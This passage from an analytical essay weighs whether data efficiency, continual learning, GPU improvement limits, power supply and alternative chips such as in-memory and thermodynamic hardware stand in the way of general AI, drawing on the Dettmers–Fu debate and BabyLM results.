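Brains also seem to learn from far less data. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Some now use even more, such as Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times the 100 million for a child.

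That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Llama was learning law, chemistry and programming as well as English. But the gap also appears outside text. A 2025 forum post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, says that the StarCraft II program AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice. The post concludes that general intelligence requires fast learning, and that more chips won't provide it. However, this calculation leaves out the years of experience with maps, objects and opponents that a human player brings to the game.

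The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. The standard tracks allow up to 10 million or 100 million words, up to ten passes through them, and unlimited computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Ten passes through the larger set add up to a billion words, so even these models can process more words than a child hears.

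In the first challenge, the winning models outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words. This shows that with good training, models can learn from much less text, but only for what the challenge measures. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that the challenge's main benchmarks are about syntax. A hundred million words also can't contain everything a well-educated adult knows.

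More recent winners have mostly improved the training task. The 2025 winner of the language-task ranking for 10 million words hides some words in a text, learns to fill them in, and changes which words it hides during training. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) received entries from 18 teams, and the winners of all three tracks were encoder-only models, which read the words on both sides of a gap. A model that predicts only from earlier words, as chatbots normally do, came third overall, so the best method for small amounts of text may not be very different from the usual one.

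### Whether evolution and the senses close the gap

A common reply is that children get much of their data from elsewhere. They see, hear and touch things, and people respond to what they say. By one common estimate, an eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, so one eye has sent

$$\frac{10^7 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{8} \approx 7 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

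Eleven trillion words of text, at about 6 bytes each, come to $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. By this measure, a child and a language model get similar amounts of data. But much of the data an eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Sensory data may explain a lot of what people know about the physical world, but it doesn't explain as well how quickly they learn language.

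Attempts to give small models these extra sources have disappointed so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry in the interaction track outperformed the models in the text-only track, and that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baselines. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on dialogue and then rewarded for good replies. Its best version chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 56% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline and 50% for guessing. Researchers may not yet know how to use interaction in training, so these results don't show that it is useless to children.

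Evolution can't have supplied much stored knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 million bytes, and only some of it concerns the brain. The text Llama trained on is nearly 90,000 times larger. Evolution could have supplied a good learning algorithm and a helpful starting arrangement of neurons, which take much less space to describe. This agrees with Byrnes's view of the cortex, and it means a programmer could write the missing ingredient.

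### Whether chips cause the appetite for data

A chip determines how quickly a network trains but not how much it learns from each sentence. Accelerators can reduce the amount of data a network needs, because they make it practical to train on a small dataset many times or to test many training methods on it.

GPUs and TPUs do increase data use slightly through large batches. When a chip processes many examples before changing the weights, it processes the later ones with weights that don't yet reflect the earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' fitted formula, training at the critical batch size uses about twice as much text as training with very small batches. This doubling is wasteful, but tiny compared with a factor of 110,000.

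The selection claim is a less direct explanation. For years text was nearly free and chip time was expensive, so companies looked for methods that learned the most per operation, even if they learned little per word. If good text becomes scarce, companies will have a reason to look for methods that learn more per word, and they could do much of that research on the GPUs they already own.

### What personal weights would cost

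The lack of continual learning is more likely to be a hardware problem. People's brains change as they work, but *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) notes that nearly all commercial assistants keep their weights fixed for every user and store what they need to remember as text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says providers update their models centrally, every few weeks or months.

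Fixed weights are cheap because users can share them. A server that generates a token for each of $u$ users in one pass reads the weights only once, so its arithmetic intensity is about $u$ operations per byte. If everyone's experience had changed the weights in a different way, the chip would have to read a separate set for each person. With $N$ weights of 2 bytes each, it would do about $2Nu$ operations and read $2Nu$ bytes, so the intensity would be

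$$\frac{2Nu}{2Nu} = 1$$

Adding users would no longer help, and an H100 would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

An H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read all 16 billion bytes of a model with 8 billion weights. With 300 users sharing those weights, it could produce up to about 60,000 tokens a second, as long as conversations are short enough that attention's stored records add little to the reading time. If each user had personal weights, it would produce about 210 tokens a second. At \$2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens would then cost about \$2.70 instead of about 1 cent. The chip's memory could hold at most five people's weights at a time.

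Changing the weights takes more memory than running the model, which needs 2 bytes per weight. A common training method adds 2 bytes for the correction to each weight, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each step. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 billion bytes for this model, before counting the intermediate results that backpropagation has to keep.

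A brain doesn't have to move its weights, and neither would a chip that computed inside its memory. But each person's weights would then occupy separate memory, just as each person has a separate brain, and that memory would sit idle whenever the person wasn't using it.

These figures support the cost claim only for models that learn separately from each individual. A company could update one model for all its employees and still process their requests together. Someone who runs a model at home already processes one request at a time. An RTX 4090 can read 16 billion bytes about 60 times a second, which is enough to generate text faster than people read it.

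### Why new learning overwrites old

Even if memory were free, a network that learned from each new experience would tend to lose what it knew before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can happen in a network with just two weights, whose output is $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$:

1. The network should learn to output 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Training finds $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, which is correct.
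2. Now it should also output 3 for the input $(1, 0)$. Since $x_2$ is zero, the error can't affect $w_2$, and training raises $w_1$ to 3.
3. The network gets the new example right, but for the old input $(1, 1)$ it now outputs 4 instead of 2.

The network can get both examples right with $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, and training on the two together would find these weights. It forgot the old example because the new one contained no information about it. The same forgetting would happen on any chip that followed the same learning rule.

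Large models have more room but share their weights among far more facts. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model. It also found that forgetting isn't always complete in models that learn one fact after another. Sometimes a model stopped giving the right answer but kept the extra probability that training had given to that answer.

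Testing also gives companies a reason to keep weights fixed. People test a model for accuracy and safety before and after its release, and the results apply only to the weights they tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in a released model is that it invalidates these results, not that it uses GPU time. It proposes restricting training to changes that leave the released 4-bit file the same. A model that changes every day would need new tests on a brain-like chip too.

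### Remedies tried in 2025 and 2026

One remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. A low-rank add-on replaces $W$ with

$$W + AB$$

where $A$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $B$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have about 131,000 weights, or 0.78% of the original. This also solves much of the batching problem, since the server still reads $W$ once for everyone and needs only the add-on for each person. If the add-on is a fraction $f$ of the model, the intensity is about

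$$\frac{u}{1 + fu}$$

With 300 users and $f = 0.0078$, that is about 90 operations per byte, so the H100 could run at 30% of its peak speed instead of 0.3%. For the 8-billion-weight model, each person's add-on would take about 125 million bytes.

Low-rank add-ons reduce forgetting but don't prevent it. In 2025, researchers at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with low-rank add-ons, and by only 11% with a third method that taught the new facts just as well. In the third method, the model had a large table of memory slots, and the researchers changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Changing a few scattered slots resembles how a brain might store a memory, but GPUs can run this training method.

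Another remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new ones, as in the network with two weights. *CLaaS* stores a model's experiences from real use and trains the model on them again. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* proposes a cycle like waking and sleeping. During the day, the model keeps new facts as text in its context. At night, the system writes short practice conversations about those facts and trains the model's weights on them.

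In a 2025 MIT project called SEAL, a model learned to write its own study notes. After training on its notes about a passage, it answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But it still got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned later ones.

Some models change part of their weights while they read. In late 2025, researchers tested one such method, end-to-end test-time training, on models with 3 billion weights. These models' predictions improved with longer texts as much as a full-attention model's did, and they ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. However, the weight updates mainly compress the current text, and the model starts the next text without them unless someone saves them.

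Storing information outside the network avoids both forgetting and the need for separate weights for each user. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping recent facts and preferences in external memory and retrieving them when relevant. This is enough for remembering a customer's address, but Byrnes's objection to learning from notes still applies to difficult subjects.

The computing cost of nightly training looks small. If an 8-billion-weight model practised on 100,000 tokens a night for one person, it would need about

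$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^5 \approx 5 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 could do this in about 12 seconds, for less than a cent. Running the model with a personal add-on would cost perhaps three times as much as running the shared one. Companies charge enough for their best assistants that many customers could cover such costs, which suggests that forgetting and the need for fresh testing are now bigger obstacles than the chips.

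## How much longer accelerators can improve

The exhaustion claim is that accelerators may stop improving before anyone can afford to run the programs that general intelligence needs, even if accelerators are able to run them. Two researchers who specialize in making neural networks run faster disagreed about this in December 2025. Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs will no longer improve in any way that matters. Within a week, Dan Fu, who leads GPU software work at the cloud company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

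### The argument that GPUs have peaked

Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data between memory and the arithmetic units, so memory becomes relatively less efficient with each generation. For example, a processor's small L1 cache and larger L3 cache use the same technology, but the L3 cache is slower because its data is farther away. He thinks engineers could easily build a chip that does $10^{19}$ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

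He says the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow this way, because doubling the length doubles both the wire's resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage. Designers can place amplifiers along the wire so that the delay grows only in proportion to its length, which is less steep than he suggests, but the amplifiers take up space and use energy.

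Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from features engineers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips right beside the processor), circuits that fetch data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Number formats are the clearest example, because each halving of the bits lets the same silicon do roughly twice as many operations, but two more halvings from 4 bits would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values. Dettmers helped work out which short formats are best, and he expects any further change to save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

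Dettmers accepts that scaling works, but argues that steady progress takes exponentially more resources. Under the scaling law fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, for instance, each further 11% cut in a language model's loss takes ten times the computation. Dettmers thinks improving GPUs used to cancel this out, so companies got steady progress for roughly steady increases in spending. If GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially instead. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

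None of this supports the idea that accelerators perform the wrong kind of computation. Dettmers calls the transformer "close to physically optimal" because it moves and combines information in the simplest ways. He thinks brains have reached a similar limit, since a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply a fetus with a larger brain. But a company can spread a model over 100,000 chips, while a brain depends on the food one body can eat, so a limit on one chip limits AI only when more chips are too expensive. His conclusion about AGI also depends on his requirement that AGI do physical work, which has little to do with GPUs.

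### How much of the chips goes unused

Fu replies that companies waste most of the computing power they already have. According to his figures, summarized in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%.

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to check the figure for training. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At 6 operations per weight per token, each GPU did

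$$\frac{6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})}{(2.66 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}$$

useful operations a second. That is 17% of the GPU's peak for 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for most of the multiplications, but 35% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. Switching to a faster format can therefore make a company look more wasteful even while training speeds up. Other companies do worse. The Information reports that xAI, with around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, was using about 11% of their arithmetic, according to a person who saw an internal memo.

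Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful computation from the same chips. Training computation has grown by four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI, so a doubling equals five or six months of growth. Starting from 20%, even perfect utilization, which nobody achieves, would multiply the computation by only five, or 12 to 14 months of growth. Chips themselves improve more slowly. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate a doubling takes more than two and a half years.

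Even perfect software would leave some of an accelerator's arithmetic capacity unused because of the data-movement problem that Dettmers describes. An H100 generating text for 30 people at once spends so much time waiting for data from memory that it can use at most about a tenth of its peak arithmetic speed.

Programmers can partly get around this limit by getting more tokens from each read of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together in one pass. If the large model accepts three, it has produced three tokens while reading its weights once. Fu discusses his company's version of this method in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate with Dettmers.

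Fu also argues that today's models don't yet show what the newest hardware can do, because companies trained them on older hardware. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported in August 2025 that no company had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, because the software wasn't ready and the racks weren't reliable enough. The largest runs still used H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, points out that older hardware generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning slowly, which may leave time for fewer training steps in a run of a few months.

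In the debate with Dettmers, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the tuned routines for GPUs. If so, it should get easier to reduce the waste and to test unusual designs that lack good kernels, such as capsule networks. That would weaken both the exhaustion claim and the selection claim.

### Whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018

Accelerators have kept improving by the usual measures. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, with its recent GB300. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and does roughly 200 times the work, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. If nine years separate the two, that is a gain of nearly 50% a year. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which presumably give a 4-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one, so the use of shorter numbers can't explain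 all of the gain.

But this comparison starts before 2018 and includes tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. A fairer test of Dettmers's claim starts with the V100, NVIDIA's leading data-centre chip in 2018, which already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. The prices here are rough:

| | V100 | H100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 989 trillion | 7.9 times |
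| Bytes read per second | 0.9 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 3.7 times |
| Price | \$10,000 | \$30,000 | 3 times |
| Operations per dollar | | | 2.6 times |
| Bytes per dollar | | | 1.2 times |

Arithmetic per dollar more than doubled without a change in number format, so the claim of a 2018 peak is wrong for arithmetic. The claim is nearly right for memory speed, which limits how fast a model can generate text for a single user.

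Longer records show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the arithmetic speed of GPUs doubles every 2.3 years and their arithmetic per dollar every 2.1 years. According to a copy of the report on ALLPCB, memory improved more slowly, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. In StationLM's podcast interview *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who heads a chip start-up, says that the current kind of memory is "not getting hugely better" and that the time it takes to read all of a model's weights sets a minimum delay.

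That minimum time has hardly changed for a chip whose memory is full. A V100 with 32 billion bytes of memory takes about 36 milliseconds to read all of it. Each GPU in a GB300 system has 288 billion bytes and can read 8 trillion bytes a second, so a full read also takes about 36 milliseconds. The newer chip can hold a model nine times as large, but with a model that size it can't produce a token any faster than the V100 can with a model that fills its own memory.

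Stronger competition could also make computation cheaper, even if chips stayed the same. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA earns relatively high margins, so its chips offer less performance per dollar than some that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU v6e.

Dettmers has a stronger case about the one-off features. Epoch AI finds that the raw number of operations per second rose by only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats provided further gains. If those extra gains are over, progress would slow seriously, but chips would still double in speed about every four years.

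The last of the one-off features, 4-bit number formats, isn't fully used yet either. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting DeepSeek-R1 to its NVFP4 format kept scores within about 1% of the 8-bit version on most tests. In a training comparison, MXFP4, another 4-bit format, needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss. Both formats store numbers in small blocks that share a scale, but NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and MXFP4 blocks of 32. Smaller blocks fit the numbers more closely but need more scales, so NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per number on average, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. Dettmers expects this sort of trade-off. The results come from a company that sells 4-bit chips, but they support Fu's view that most models haven't yet benefited from 4-bit training.

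### Money, power and memory

Dettmers's account of the past has a larger problem than the date of the peak. If training computation grew by four to five times a year and chips became only 30% more cost-effective, better chips can't have paid for most of the growth. Dividing one by the other leaves a factor of

$$\frac{4}{1.3} \approx 3.1 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{5}{1.3} \approx 3.8$$

a year, which came mainly from using more chips for longer. Companies were already spending exponentially more. Freezing price-performance tomorrow would slow the growth somewhat, but it wouldn't remove its main cause.

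But the main cause can't last. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had about \$7 billion worth of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. The cost of the leading machine had been growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, and its power use had been doubling yearly. After five more years at those rates, the leading machine would have about \$170 billion worth of hardware and need nearly 10,000 megawatts. A few companies might manage that, but hardly anyone could afford another five years of such growth.

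Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 forecast, estimated that a network of data centres across the United States could get 2 to 45 gigawatts of power. That would be enough for training runs of $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ operations, or 1,000 to 100,000 times as many as GPT-4's. If training computation kept growing by four to five times a year from GPT-4's training in 2022, it would reach the lower figure around 2027 and the higher one around 2030. According to the forecast, a company could go further by paying for new power stations three to five years ahead. It also found that chip supply depended on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

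Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which means it grows about 2.3-fold a year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, so the largest site can do about 3.2 times as much computation each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Running at peak speed, the chips shipped in the third quarter could do about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, twice what Dettmers estimated in 2015 for a human brain.

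Politics may become a limit before physics does. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2026 that American data-centre construction was largely secure for 2027 but less so for 2028, and that the biggest risk was a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas. A brain-like chip would need fewer permits if it used much less power, so such a freeze would increase demand for alternatives.

### Getting more from the same computation

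Better methods can also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a set level of performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold each year, which would halve the computation needed every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

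These estimates don't all measure the same thing, though they seem to agree closely. Epoch AI's is about training a model, Gundlach's uses the price of running one, and Amodei's is a guess. Epoch AI's figure also came with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is too wide to forecast much from. Over five years, halving every 14 months would make training about 20 times more efficient, while halving every 5 months would make it about 4,000 times more so.

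Even progress at the slow end would keep making AI cheaper if chips stopped improving altogether. Dettmers expects that progress to run out too. He argues that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less, and he expects only "very minimal gains" from state-space models and other changes to attention. Olmo Hybrid is a counterexample, since its recurrent layers roughly halved the training needed to match a transformer on exam questions, about the same gain as Fu's doubling of chip use. Dettmers is probably right that a field can't find many gains of that size in the same place, and researchers with fewer new chips would also test fewer ideas.

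His essay also suggests that better research can make up for having less hardware. He praises small Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai, for coming close to the best models with far fewer resources, and warns that better research could turn larger companies' hardware into a liability. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, he describes a method for training programming agents that was developed with only 32 GPUs at first. Its basic version costs \$500 to run and beat the previous best open-source method. If ideas can replace that much hardware, the end of GPU improvement is a smaller obstacle to general intelligence than he claims.

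Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the largest gains to come from designing models, software and chips together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he says that many twofold improvements could combine into a hundredfold one, which would take between six and seven doublings that all work together. He also says that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and that TPUs struggle to run the model. Designing everything together can therefore keep accelerators improving for longer, but it also worsens the hardware lottery, because people have less reason to try another chip when their model is built around one.

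### How the dated predictions have fared

Dettmers gave several dates, and by late November 2026 some of them were close enough to judge:

- **A plateau in AI progress.** In a thread that he recalls in the essay, he suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, after which meaningful improvements might not come. The best models have since improved on nearly every widely used test, so this was wrong for at least the first year.
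- **One or two more years of scaling.** The shorter deadline falls in December 2026. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, so further growth had clearly not become physically infeasible. But outsiders can't tell how much of the new capacity went into larger training runs. The longer deadline, December 2027, is still open.
- **The end of gains at the level of racks and data centres,** "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". Epoch AI also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against the 2.6 times for computing capacity. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Gains of that size are what Fu predicted, and they had not run out by November 2026.
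- **No more meaningful improvement in GPUs.** This needs several years of price and performance data for chips released after December 2025, so it is too early to say.

Dettmers and Fu disagree less about daily use than the titles of their articles suggest. In January 2026, Dettmers wrote that AI agents should write more than 90% of code and text. Both he and Fu expected more varied hardware and designs beyond the standard transformer.

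### What other kinds of chip promise

Many commercial rivals to NVIDIA's GPUs are also accelerators. Amazon's Trainium chip is now good for both training and running models, according to SemiAnalysis. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), a podcast interview, Patel says that competitors would beat NVIDIA on cost and performance if it made only its main chip, and that acquiring Groq helps it serve other parts of the market.

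Groq's chip trades memory capacity for speed. It keeps weights on the processor itself, where it can read 80 trillion bytes a second, about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory. But each chip holds only 230 million bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights of one byte each needs 35 chips. Dettmers's point about distance applies here, since only a small amount of memory can fit very close to the processor.

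One of the best in-memory chips, built by IBM, has 64 cores of phase-change memory, a material that stores a weight as its electrical conductivity. The chip recognized small colour photographs with about 93% accuracy and did up to 9.8 trillion operations a second per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, which is about 2.8 trillion at 8 bits. On that basis, IBM's chip is about 3.5 times as efficient. It used an older manufacturing process, so a newer version might do better.

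But its 64 cores hold only about 4.2 million weights. An 8-billion-weight model would need about 1,900 such chips, and they would have to send data to one another, the kind of data movement that in-memory computing is supposed to avoid. Analog chips also have to convert their currents into digital numbers before passing them on, and more precise converters use more energy.

Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise instead of suppressing it. Their circuits flip at random between 0 and 1, and an input $x$ sets how often each one is 1:

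$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Connected circuits influence one another's inputs, so the whole chip settles into random patterns with probabilities the programmer chooses. A GPU has to generate such patterns by drawing random numbers one after another. Extropic, a start-up, estimated in 2025 that a chip of this kind could match a GPU on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate was based on an analysis of a proposed system and was for very small images. Nobody outside the company seems to have shown a similar advantage on a language model.

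Such firms also have to compete with accelerators that keep improving while the firms develop their chips. If a chip takes three years to develop and accelerators become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the accelerators improve about 2.7 times in that period, and a chip's advantage of 3.5 times shrinks to 1.3. An advantage of 10,000 times would still be large. If Dettmers is right that GPUs have stopped improving, smaller advantages would last too, and rival chips would have their best chance yet of attracting investment.
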